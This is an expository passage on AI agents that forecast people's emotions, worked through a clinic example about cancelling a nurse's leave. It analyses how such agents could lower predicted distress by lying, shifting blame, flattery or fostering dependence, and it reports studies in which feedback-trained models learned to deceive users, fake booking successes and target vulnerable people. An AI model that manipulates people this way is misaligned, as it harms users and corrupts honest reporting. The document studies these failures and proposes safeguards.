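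Asking the person is usually the best way to correct a prediction, because it replaces a guess about a group with information about an individual. But a nurse may say what she thinks her employer wants to hear, and emotion words don't always translate. Belay and colleagues note, for example, that Tahitian has no direct word for sadness. The agent can reduce both problems by asking practical questions, such as what the nurse would miss, whether she could do it another day, and which alternatives she would accept. It should also make clear that she can refuse.

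### Stereotypes and differences within a country

National averages are a poor guide to any one person's emotions. In the 2007 experiment, whether a student was German or Tongan accounted for about 4% of the variation in anger ratings and 27% in guilt ratings. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads suggests that a randomly chosen Tongan student would give a higher anger rating than a randomly chosen German student about two times in five.

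Suppose a nurse who grew up in Tonga works with Dana. An agent that applied the averages to this nurse would expect her to be less angry than a German nurse, and might cancel her leave first. It would be treating her worse because of where she grew up, based on a difference that may not apply to her. Even if she did feel less anger, she would still lose the same day of leave.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how to treat members of a group, and note that class, region, generation and migration all affect how people in one country express emotion. Turdubaeva and Lee suggest that systems could infer a person's background from signs such as location, native language and writing style, but acknowledge that a system can't know someone's culture without being told. A guess from a name or an accent would be a poor basis for deciding whose leave to cancel.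 A safer use of cultural evidence is to increase the agent's uncertainty. If people from some places often stay quiet when they are upset, the agent should be less confident that any quiet nurse, including Dana, is content.

### Mistaking silence for consent

Some errors matter much more than others. Confusing shame with guilt rarely changes whether an action harms someone, but it may affect how the clinic should break the news, since a nurse who fears losing face would want to hear it in private. Predicting anger where there is none may lead only to an unnecessary phone call. Mistaking anger for sadness is worse, because the clinic may console someone without fixing the problem it caused.

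The most dangerous error is to take restraint in complaining for absence of injury. Suppose 30% of cancellations hurt a nurse badly, and nobody complains unless badly hurt. If injured nurses complain 80% of the time, the chance that a silent nurse is badly hurt is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 8%

If they complain only 20% of the time, it is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26%

In the second case, silence is hardly evidence, since the risk was 30% before the agent knew whether she had complained. An agent that learned at a clinic where people speak up would underestimate the risk to silent nurses by a factor of three if it moved to one where they don't. It would also be unlikely to discover the mistake, because each cancellation without a complaint would look like a success.

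More data on complaints would not correct this, because it would still leave out the nurses who don't complain. The clinic needs evidence that doesn't depend on a nurse's willingness to object, such as how many days each nurse has lost, how much notice she got and what she had planned. It could also have someone outside management interview a random sample of the nurses who said nothing.

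## Using the prediction when the agent decides

Once the clinic's agent can predict how staff will feel about each option, it needs a rule for using the predictions, and the choice of rule can change the decision. The agent could subtract the strength of the predicted negative emotion from an option's value, reject any option for which that strength exceeds a limit, ask the affected person first, or give the prediction to a manager who decides.

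All four rules also work with an estimate of welfare loss, which is usually the better thing to predict when the agent is deciding about someone's leave. The examples here mostly use emotion because that is what appraisal theory predicts.

### Four uses of a predicted emotion

With a penalty, the agent gives each option *a* a score and chooses the highest:

score(*a*) = *V*(*a*) − λ Σ *E*ᵢ(*a*)

*V*(*a*) is how well option *a* does the task, *E*ᵢ(*a*) is the expected negative emotion of person *i*, and the sum covers everyone affected. The weight λ sets how much task value is needed to make up for negative emotion. At λ = 1, one more point of task value makes up for one more point of somebody's distress or anger. Someone at the clinic has to choose λ, since appraisal theory does not specify its value.

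With a limit *L*, the agent solves a different problem:

maximise *V*(*a*) subject to *E*ᵢ(*a*) ≤ *L* for every person *i*

The rule excludes any option that pushes anyone above *L*, however much it would help others. If every option breaks the limit, the clinic needs a fallback, such as referring the choice to a manager.

Under the third rule, the agent stops and asks Dana when its prediction is worrying. Her answer then replaces the agent's guess about her plans. But asking takes time, and some staff may not feel free to refuse.

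Under the fourth, the agent sends a manager the options along with its predictions. Appraisals are particularly useful here because the manager can check them. "Dana may have important plans, and nobody has asked for volunteers" gives the manager two things to check, which a number like "6.3" doesn't. But managers have limited attention. In the earlier example of a trial, the more sensitive agent raised 39 alarms to find nine severe cases. A manager who learns that about three in four warnings don't involve a severe case may stop reading them.

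### Dana's case under a penalty and a limit

The table applies the first two rules to the clinic's options. All the numbers are invented, and the 6.3 comes from the earlier calculation of Dana's distress and anger. Asking for volunteers has a lower task value than cancelling because it takes time and may fail.

| Option | Task value | Expected negative emotion | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Within a limit of 4 per person? |
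|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel Dana's leave | 10 | 6.3 | 6.85 | 3.7 | No |
| Ask for volunteers | 7 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Leave the shift unfilled | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | −3 | Yes |

The agent asks for volunteers at a weight of λ = 1 but cancels Dana's leave at 0.5. The two options tie at a weight of about 0.55, where 10 − 6.3λ = 7 − 0.8λ. The limit rules out cancelling her leave, whatever the weight.

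If the agent asks and nobody volunteers, Dana would hold the clinic less accountable for cancelling her leave, which by the earlier figures reduces her expected negative emotion to 4.5. With a weight of 1, cancelling now scores 5.5 against −3 for leaving the shift unfilled, so the agent cancels. Under the limit, the agent still can't cancel, so the shift stays unfilled even if it is in intensive care.

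With the penalty, the agent can take such urgency into account. If the task values doubled to 20 and 14, cancelling would score higher than asking for volunteers, 13.7 to 13.2, at a weight of 1. But anyone who exaggerates the importance of a shift can also justify cancelling almost any leave. A limit is harder to get around in this way, so it suits an agent that works unsupervised, provided that a manager can make exceptions.

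### How an error changes the decision

The score of 6.3 is based on the agent being 90% confident that Dana wants to go to the wedding. The next table shows how that score changes as the agent's confidence falls, with asking for volunteers still scoring 6.2 at a weight of 1.

| Confidence | Expected negative emotion if cancelled | Score for cancelling at λ = 1 | Within a limit of 4? | Gain from asking Dana first |
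|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 3.7 | No | 0.38 |
| 0.55 | 3.85 | 6.15 | Yes | 1.71 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 | Yes | 0.96 |

At a confidence of 0.3, the agent would cancel under the penalty, and the limit would also allow it, so neither rule protects Dana. The 2.1 is an average, but in this simplified model she will feel either 7, if she is going to the wedding, or nothing. A safer limit would exclude any option with more than, say, a 10% chance of pushing someone above 4. That would rule out cancelling, which has a 30% chance of causing a 7.

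The last column shows how much a truthful answer from Dana would raise the expected score, before subtracting any penalty for asking. At a confidence of 0.3, the agent's best score without asking is 7.9. If it asks, there is a 30% chance that she mentions the wedding and the agent turns to volunteers, for a score of 6.2. Otherwise it cancels leave that she doesn't mind losing, for a score of 10. The average is 8.86, a gain of 0.96.

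Dana's answer is worth most when the agent is nearly undecided. An agent that asked only when expected emotion exceeded 4 would ask her in the first row, where her answer is worth least, and not in the other two. The agent should instead ask whenever a plausible answer would change its decision.

### An agent that appraises its own plans

Researchers have designed several agents that take feelings or welfare into account when they choose. In *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (2013), by Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, the agent is a fictional character that uses appraisals to choose between plans. It gives each plan the utility

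*u* = (joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach)

Joy and distress depend on the goals the plan would achieve or block. Pride and self-reproach depend on the moral values it would restore or violate. The program calculates each emotion by multiplying the importance of those goals or values by the plan's chance of success and dividing by the plan's cost.

In the paper's example, Max wants a chocolate that belongs to Mary. He can steal it or ask for it. Suppose the chocolate is worth 1 to him, both plans have a cost of 1, and stealing works 90% of the time, compared with 50% for asking. If honesty has an importance of 0.6, stealing scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36 and asking scores 0.5, so he asks. If its importance is 0.3, stealing scores 0.63, so he steals.

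All four emotions are Max's own. Mary's distress at losing her chocolate counts only to the extent that Max's honesty happens to protect her. An agent of this kind would spare Dana's leave only if a programmer had given it a value such as keeping promises. That value would protect Dana even if the agent knew nothing about the wedding, but a forecast of her feelings could not.

The formula divides self-reproach by the effort a plan takes and multiplies it by the plan's chance of success. Oddly, this means Max reproaches himself less for a theft that takes more effort or will probably fail, even though he is just as dishonest.

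Battaglino and colleagues had not yet implemented the model. In a later experiment, reported in *A Character Model with Moral Emotions* (2014), Battaglino and Damiano found that people's expectations of characters' emotions matched the predictions of their value-based model. This is evidence that the characters are believable, but it doesn't show that the characters' choices spare anyone harm. The agents in Dias and Paiva's *I Want to Be Your Friend* do reason about other people's emotions, but they do so to strengthen their relationships with those people.

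### Agents that count other people's rewards

Other systems skip appraisals and estimate welfare directly, as the reward that someone else can expect. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, trained a simulated robot by reinforcement learning, with a neural network that estimates its future reward. To estimate how well another creature is doing, the program swaps the two positions on its map and uses the same network to value the robot's new position. It then trains the robot to maximise

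β × (value of its own position) + (1 − β) × (value of the other's position)

where β is the robot's selfishness.

In the first test, the robot shared a grid with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned a point for each step it survived. A harmed cat left the grid, which removed the only danger to the robot, so more selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. A fixed penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also reduced harm, but a programmer had to foresee that harm.

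In the second test, the robot shared nine batteries with a simulated human. The first battery either collected was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. Rewards were most equal when the robot gave both sides the same weight. With a selfishness of 0.25, it collected fewer batteries than the human, who was wandering at random.

The method has the same weakness as double appraisal, because it assumes that others want what the robot wants. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not. They suggest letting the other party signal a large loss, but Dana could send that signal only after losing her leave.

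Two newer systems also consider another agent's state. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), an agent weights the other agent's expected payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents learn how their own internal states produce emotional expressions, then use that knowledge to interpret a partner's expressions and learn to help. Because the second method relies on the partner's expressions, it can't forecast a reaction.

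Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, don't assume that others share the agent's wants. Their agent has a list of possible value functions, each of which gives the future reward that others could expect from a given state of the world. When it finishes its task and leaves the world in state *s*′, its reward for that last step is

α₁*r*₁ + γα₂ Σ *P*(*V*) *V*(*s*′)

*r*₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, *P*(*V*) is the probability that the value function *V* is the right one, and γ is the discount factor. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's, respectively.

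In one test, two agents each had to build a box in a simulated workshop that had only one key. They worked at the same time, so the first agent's reward included a share of the second's at every step. The table shows each agent's reward when α₁ was 1. The rewards are negative because agents lose a point at every step.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
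| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent waits and lets the second use the key first, which doesn't improve the total. In Dana's case, cancelling her leave gains 3 points of task value over asking for volunteers but causes 5.5 more points of negative emotion, so a very small weight won't protect her.

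Unlike predicted emotions, value functions can include losses that nobody notices. But Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to obtain realistic value functions. For the clinic, that would mean finding out what each nurse wants, which is also the hardest part of predicting emotions.

### An assistant that leaves the choice to the person

*Towards Empathetic Planning* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2019) describes an assistant that makes suggestions and lets the person decide. In the main example, Alice has panic disorder and walks to work because she fears crowded buses. The assistant knows that a bus on a similar route is nearly empty, but Alice thinks it is always crowded. A planner that ignored her fear would recommend the fastest bus, which she couldn't bring herself to board. The empathetic planner works out what Alice believes and how hard each plan would be for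 her, then suggests the nearly empty bus and tells her it isn't crowded.

The program doesn't compute appraisals or emotions, which the researchers leave to future work. It represents Alice's fear as a high cost for certain plans, and the researchers assume they already know these costs. They showed 40 people 12 written scenarios. For the nine with an empathetic assistant, 87% agreed it had taken Alice's perspective, and 82% said they would find it helpful in her place. On a five-point scale, ratings of the assistant's empathy averaged 4.21, compared with 1.72 for an assistant that assumed Alice saw the world as it did.

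The other assistant was easy to beat, because it sent a woman who fears crowds onto a crowded bus. The participants also judged stories, so the study doesn't show that real users would be better off. Still, the clinic could use the same approach by offering Dana a choice of shifts to swap and letting her refuse them all.

### Emotional limits and lasting records

A more recent proposal limits emotional cost. Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, have in mind apps that support people with mental illness or addiction. Their agent would choose its way of acting to

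maximise E[Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ *C*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*

E is the expected value, *R* is the reward at each step for keeping a user engaged, *C* is the emotional or ethical cost, and *d* is the highest total cost the designer will accept. The program would detect emotions from signs such as wording or tone of voice, without computing appraisals. Keerthana and Gupta propose testing this in simulation but report no results.

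Their limit applies to the expected total, which is much weaker than a limit for each person. Suppose the clinic faces Dana's situation many times and allows an average negative emotion of 4 per decision. The agent would get the most task value by cancelling leave in about 58% of cases and asking for volunteers in the rest, since 0.58 × 6.3 + 0.42 × 0.8 is about 4. The cancelled leave could be Dana's every time. A limit of 4 per person would rule out all of these cancellations.

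To enforce the limit during training, the program would raise a penalty weight whenever the average cost exceeded *d* and lower it whenever the average cost fell below *d*. The designer would then not have to choose λ, but someone would still have to choose *d*.

In *Emotional Cost Functions for AI Safety*, Mopgar (2026) proposes that agents keep lasting records of irreversible harm. After a serious loss, a language model writes a first-person account of what the loss means and adds it to a running story. Every later prompt includes the story, and the model must state its level of "dread" before it acts. Mopgar calls these records "suffering" but does not claim that the model feels anything.

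In a trading simulation, Mopgar gave agents the same history of losses as numerical penalties, a suffering record, or a plain-text account, then offered each agent a moderately risky investment in ten separate runs. The agent with only numerical penalties refused it nine times. The agent with the suffering record made a smaller investment nine times, and the one with the plain-text account did so all ten times. In a content moderation test with five runs each, the agent with numerical penalties flagged a harmless soup recipe three times, and the other two always allowed it.

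The plain-text accounts therefore worked as well as the suffering records, probably because both explained what had gone wrong. Mopgar also reports that the full system produced ten phrases of "personal grounding" in one conversation, while an ordinary language model produced none. But the full system's prompts asked the model what it was carrying from the past. The trading losses were the agent's own, although the moderation records described harm to others, such as a user who suffered kidney damage after following a post the agent had left up.

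For the clinic, a plain note would be enough: "Cancelled approved leave without asking what it was for. The nurse missed her sister's wedding." The agent would learn much more from this than from a penalty of 6.3. But such a record helps only after someone has been hurt, and only if the agent finds out about the harm.

### Adding up across people

The penalty formula adds up everyone's negative emotion. Suppose leaving the shift unfilled makes 30 patients wait a little longer, and each feels 0.25 points of annoyance. The total is 7.5, more than Dana's 6.3, so the agent would cancel her leave even if the two options had the same task value. Many people would object that no number of slightly longer waits is as bad as a missed wedding.

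The agent could instead compare the worst-off person under each option. It would then spare Dana, because 0.25 is less than 6.3. But it would also spare her if each of the 30 patients felt 6 points of distress, because the comparison doesn't depend on how many people an option affects.

In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, several simulated agents want to play with the same doll, and where the first agent leaves it depends on the rule that agent follows. When it maximises the others' average welfare, it leaves the doll close to most of them. When it considers only the worst case, it leaves the doll where the agent furthest away has the shortest possible walk. When it counts losses but not gains, it puts the doll back where it was, because moving it would make one agent worse off.

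A compromise is to count everyone but give more weight to those who are worse off. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) includes this option. At the clinic, 30 seriously distressed patients could then outweigh Dana, but 30 mildly annoyed ones could not.

All these rules depend on one person's 6 meaning the same as another's. Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem and don't solve it. If one nurse describes every setback in stronger terms than Dana does, the agent will favour that nurse whether it adds up emotions or looks for the worst-off person.

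### Giving way to whoever is most easily upset

Another example from the same research shows how an agent can give someone else's welfare too much weight. Alice has a garden on the shortest path to an exit, and she loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the agent ignores her welfare, it tramples the flowers. If it gives her welfare the same weight as its own, it walks around the garden. If it gives her welfare ten times that weight, it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces a third person, Bob, to take the longer route.

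The same thing can happen at the clinic without such a lopsided weight. Suppose the agent predicts a reaction of 8 from one of Dana's colleagues whenever that colleague's shifts change. With a limit of 4, the agent could never move those shifts, so the changes would fall on everyone else. If staff worked out how the agent decided, they would also have a reason to seem upset.

Capping how much any one person's emotion can count would reduce this problem, but it would also hurt people who have good reason for a strong reaction, such as the Alice who fears crowded buses. The agent should therefore check why it predicts a strong emotion, which is easier if it uses appraisals to make the prediction. If it predicts an 8 because the nurse would miss dialysis, it should respond differently than if it predicts an 8 because she dislikes any change. Estimating what each nurse would actually lose would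 further separate the two cases.

### Refusals and bad news

Sometimes the right action upsets people. Suppose Dana asks for a day off that her colleagues have already booked, and refusing her is fair but would cause her 5 points of distress. A limit of 4 points would forbid the refusal. The limit should therefore apply only to taking away something a person has a claim to, such as approved leave.

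An agent that counts only immediate reactions will withhold bad news that people need. Suppose a nurse's professional registration is about to expire, and she can't work without it. Telling her causes 5 points of distress today, while silence causes none until she loses weeks of pay. Alamdari and colleagues identify a similar flaw in their own formula. Their agent is penalized for other people's losses only when it finishes its task, so it may have an incentive never to finish.

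Counting later consequences helps, but the agent may not foresee them all, and it could still lower the harm it predicts by misleading her. The clinic should instead require the agent to pass on anything staff need to know, whatever distress it predicts. The prediction can then affect how she hears the news, for instance from a manager who phones early enough for her to renew in time.

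## Stopping the agent from managing feelings instead of avoiding harm

An agent can keep predicted distress low in two ways. It can change the event, for instance by finding a volunteer so that Dana keeps her leave. It can also change how she appraises the event, such as by cancelling her leave and persuading her that nobody was to blame.

A person's predicted negative emotion can be written as *E*(*x*, *b*), where *x* is what happens to them and *b* is what they believe about it. The agent's decisions affect *x*, and its messages affect *b*. A penalty on *E* falls by the same amount whether the agent lowers *E* through *x* or through *b*, and changing *b* is often easier because a soothing message takes seconds.

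| Method | What the agent might do | Why Dana feels less upset |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the act | Give away her place on a training course before she hears that she had one | She doesn't know there is anything to appraise |
| Shifting blame | Say that a rule required the cancellation | She no longer holds the clinic accountable |
| Lowering expectations | Keep warning staff that approved leave may not stand | She loses less compared with what she expected |
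| Flattery | Tell her she is the only nurse the patients trust | The cancellation seems partly like a compliment |
| Fostering dependence | Become the one she confides in about work | She is reluctant to quarrel with it |

These methods don't all require a false statement. If the clinic often cancels leave, a warning that leave may not stand is true.

### A lie that beats asking for volunteers

Suppose the agent could also cancel Dana's leave and tell her, falsely, that staffing rules required it. The earlier calculation gave her 4 points of distress, plus 3 points of anger because she held the clinic 0.75 accountable. If she believes the lie, accountability falls to 0 and the anger disappears. The agent is 90% confident that she wants to go to the wedding, so her expected negative emotion would be 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

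The lie therefore scores 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 at a weight of λ = 1, higher than asking for volunteers (6.2) or cancelling honestly (3.7) in the original decision table. It also stays within the limit of 4 points per person, so the agent would choose it under either rule. Dana still misses the wedding, and she is less likely to appeal because she thinks the clinic had no choice.

The result changes if the agent scores the lie by what Dana would feel if she knew everything. She would feel 4 points of distress at the loss, and 4 of anger because she would hold the clinic fully accountable. We assume another 2 points for being lied to. Her expected negative emotion is then 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the lie scores only 1.

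An ordinary forecast might include some chance *q* that Dana discovers the truth. The lie then scores 6.4 − 5.4*q*, so asking for volunteers scores higher once *q* exceeds about 4%. But if the agent has no time to ask for volunteers, cancelling honestly scores higher than lying only once *q* exceeds 50%. The agent could also raise the lie's score by making it harder to discover, for example by citing a rule too vague for Dana to look up.

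Lowering expectations works even better than lying. Suppose months of warnings have convinced Dana that she has only an even chance of keeping her leave. The cancellation then reduces her chance of going to the wedding from 0.5 to 0.1, which causes 2 points of distress and 1.5 of anger. Her expected negative emotion is 3.15 and cancelling scores 6.85, but this calculation leaves out the months she spent worrying.

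### Models trained on users' approval

An agent can learn from people's feedback to manipulate them, even if nobody programs it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, in four settings. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

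| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking, and rewards approval | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket or reservation, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
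| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The booking setting is most like the clinic, because the user can't see what the program has done and telling the truth would lead to a poor rating. In all four settings, the model began behaving harmfully within a few rounds.

Real people seeking therapy would not all reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated that experiment with a mix of users. Only 2% were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for approving of their habits. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and give the other 98% suitable advice, because this earned more reward than treating everyone alike. At the clinic, an agent trained on staff ratings might similarly learn to lie to a trusting junior nurse and tell the truth to Dana, who would check.

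Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect on the therapy model, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each training round often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

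Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. Adding safety examples improved the scores but didn't make the therapy model much safer. The model's own explanations were also a poor guide, because when the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

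These experiments show that a reward for approval can teach manipulation, but they don't show how often that happens in real products. The users were simulated, and the researchers picked settings where they expected trouble. In the advice setting, users who made the harmful choice had a good experience, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The models are also old, although the largest one tested, with 27 billion parameters, behaved the same way. Williams and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which real people rated answers and models learned to convince them that wrong answers were right.

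### Rewarding a good mood

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, made the user's mood itself the reward. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, played a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish. After each reply, it updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward for the whole conversation was

*r* = *e*_T / 100

where *e*_T is the emotion score at the end. The instructions told the model in training to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

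Training raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the model's math performance barely declined. The model also seems to have become more tactful. It still rarely gave advice, but its advice now tended to improve the user's mood, whereas before training it had made things worse.

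The benchmark is weaker evidence that people would be better off. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the model may have partly learned what DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. When the researchers made the simulated users more reserved about what they wanted, the score fell to 59.6. The main experiments involved no real people and didn't check whether comforting replies were true or whether users came to depend on them.

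The users' hidden wishes make that gap serious. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants to hear that they were not at fault, and in another 57 they want praise for what they did. A reply that wrongly absolves such a user is likely to get a higher reward than an honest one. Some scenarios do favour frankness, including 66 in which the user wants a critical analysis of what went wrong. But these scenarios only reward the model for being frank with users who want it, and other users may need frankness more.

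The model praised users more often as training went on. Wang and colleagues count this as a move towards genuine empathy, but flattery would produce the same pattern. They did show that the model wasn't improving its score just by writing longer replies.

In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the possible drawbacks of a reward for mood. Their assistant helped simulated users with tasks such as finding and booking a hotel. The table shows how it did with different rewards. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and errors are details the assistant left out or made up.

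| Reward | Tasks completed | User sentiment | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Sentiment only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Sentiment and task success | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

With the sentiment reward alone, users were happier but fewer of them got what they had asked for. Someone who looked only at sentiment would have chosen this version, which completed the fewest tasks. The drop in task completion isn't inevitable, since the same reward raised it from 47.5% to 49.8% in an assistant built on a different language model.

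### Flattery and attachment in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of training that limited flattery. Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users, and they had liked it.

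Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of goodbyes with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In their experiments, people stayed longer after these tactics mostly because they were curious or annoyed, so a developer would have been wrong to take longer conversations as a sign of contentment.

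Attachment to a chatbot can also do people good. *In praise of empathic AI* notes that people often tell chatbots things they would hide from other people, because they worry less about being judged. It says they feel as good afterwards as they do after confiding in a person, and that many of the risks also arise between humans. That is true, but a friend can't talk with millions of people and adjust each conversation to keep the person talking.

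Even training a model to sound kinder can make it less truthful. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford retrained five language models to be warmer and found that they made noticeably more mistakes on factual and medical questions. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. A clinic that retrained its agent to break bad news more gently would therefore have to retest whether the agent was accurate.

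### What the law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 separately prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

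This prohibition might not cover the lie to Dana. The lie is deceptive and may stop her from appealing, but a court might not consider a missed wedding significant harm. The prohibition would much more clearly cover a chatbot that encouraged alcohol-dependent users to keep drinking.

Article 5 also prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. An agent that forecasts Dana's feelings from her leave record probably wouldn't break the prohibition, but one that watched her face for signs of distress probably would.

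California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, has a narrower aim. It requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if the users might otherwise think it human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A company could comply and still train its chatbot to flatter people.

### Whether an agent should share people's feelings

Some researchers attribute the danger of manipulation to a lack of feeling. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that machines that understand or perform emotions without having any are liable to behave like sociopaths. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something similar. A program that computes appraisals has at most cognitive empathy, which can be used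 to manipulate people as well as to care for them.

Their remedy is to make machines vulnerable. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, describes a 2019 proposal by two of the paper's co-authors, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio. The machine would have internal variables that represent its health, and would try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) points out that a robot vacuum cleaner already does something similar when it returns to its charger. The paper suggests giving a robot a component, modelled on a brain region called the insula, that would classify its bodily states as good or bad.

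The comparison with sociopaths has limits. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, agrees that AI systems and psychopaths both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion. But a psychopath is a conscious person with impaired emotions, while nobody has shown that any AI system can feel. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that feeling nothing can help, because people's own moods often distort their judgement of what others feel. A chatbot may therefore read people's feelings more accurately, but that accuracy is just as useful for manipulating them as for helping them.

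Nerantzi also describes a third part of empathy, the motivation to help. This suggests a better reply to Christov-Moore and colleagues, which is that a designer may be able to supply something like that motivation without the feeling, by giving the agent goals and limits that protect people.

Shared feeling wouldn't guarantee honesty. If the agent really felt Dana's distress, a lie that calmed her would calm the agent too, so it would still have the same reason to lie. People tell comforting lies for much the same reason. Damasio's version avoids this problem because he wants a machine to act as if any harm to others were happening to itself, and Dana's missed wedding is a harm whether or not she is calm. But that protection depends on measuring harm correctly, which an agent without feelings could also do.

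If the proposal did produce a machine with feelings, its makers would also have to consider the machine's welfare. *Artificial consciousness* cites a call to suspend research into conscious machines until 2050 because the machines might suffer.

### Honest consolation

A ban on influencing feelings would go too far, because any message about Dana's leave will affect how she feels. Suppose nobody volunteers and her manager decides to cancel her leave. The agent could tell her that it asked eleven colleagues first, and one of them can take over at four o'clock so she can get to the evening party. If this is true, she may be less angry and less sad, and with good reason.

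She might also ask for help seeing the loss differently, a skill therapists teach. The agent could then remind her that she and her sister have planned an autumn holiday together.

Two questions can separate this kind of influence from manipulation:

- Would the message still have its effect if Dana knew everything the agent knew, including why it chose those words?
- Does the effect come from facts that matter to her situation?

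The lie about staffing rules fails the first question, since it would stop working as soon as Dana knew the truth. The second question is necessary because flattery can work even on people who see through it. B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass reported in 1997 that people enjoyed a computer's praise about as much when they were told it was unrelated to their work as when they thought it was sincere. Praise for Dana's dedication, added only to soften the news, might therefore pass the first question but would fail the second.

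The agent should tell Dana how to appeal before it offers any comfort. If it helps her accept the decision while she could still get it overturned, she may miss the wedding. The clinic benefits when she calms down, so the agent should also offer her someone to talk to who has no stake in the schedule.

### Removing the reward for deception

One safeguard is full-information scoring, in which the agent predicts what people would feel if they knew all the relevant facts. Another is to ignore effects that the agent produces by changing a person's beliefs. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a general method of this kind, path-specific objectives, in 2022. At the clinic, the agent would calculate Dana's reaction from a fixed set of beliefs, such as those she would form from a plain, accurate notice under the normal leave policy. Her real beliefs, and anything the agent did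 to change them, would not affect the score.

The table compares both methods with the ordinary score, at a weight of λ = 1.

| Option | Ordinary score | Full information | Fixed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for volunteers | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Cancel honestly | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Cancel and blame the rules | 6.4 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Cancel after months of true warnings | 6.85 | 6.85 | 3.7 |

Full-information scoring ranks the lie last. It would do so even without the invented 2 points for being lied to, because the lie would still score only 2.8. The method also counts losses that people never discover, such as Dana's missed promotion. But it doesn't correct for lowered expectations, because a fully informed Dana would still expect little, or for the outrage deficit, because she may already know that a program made the decision.

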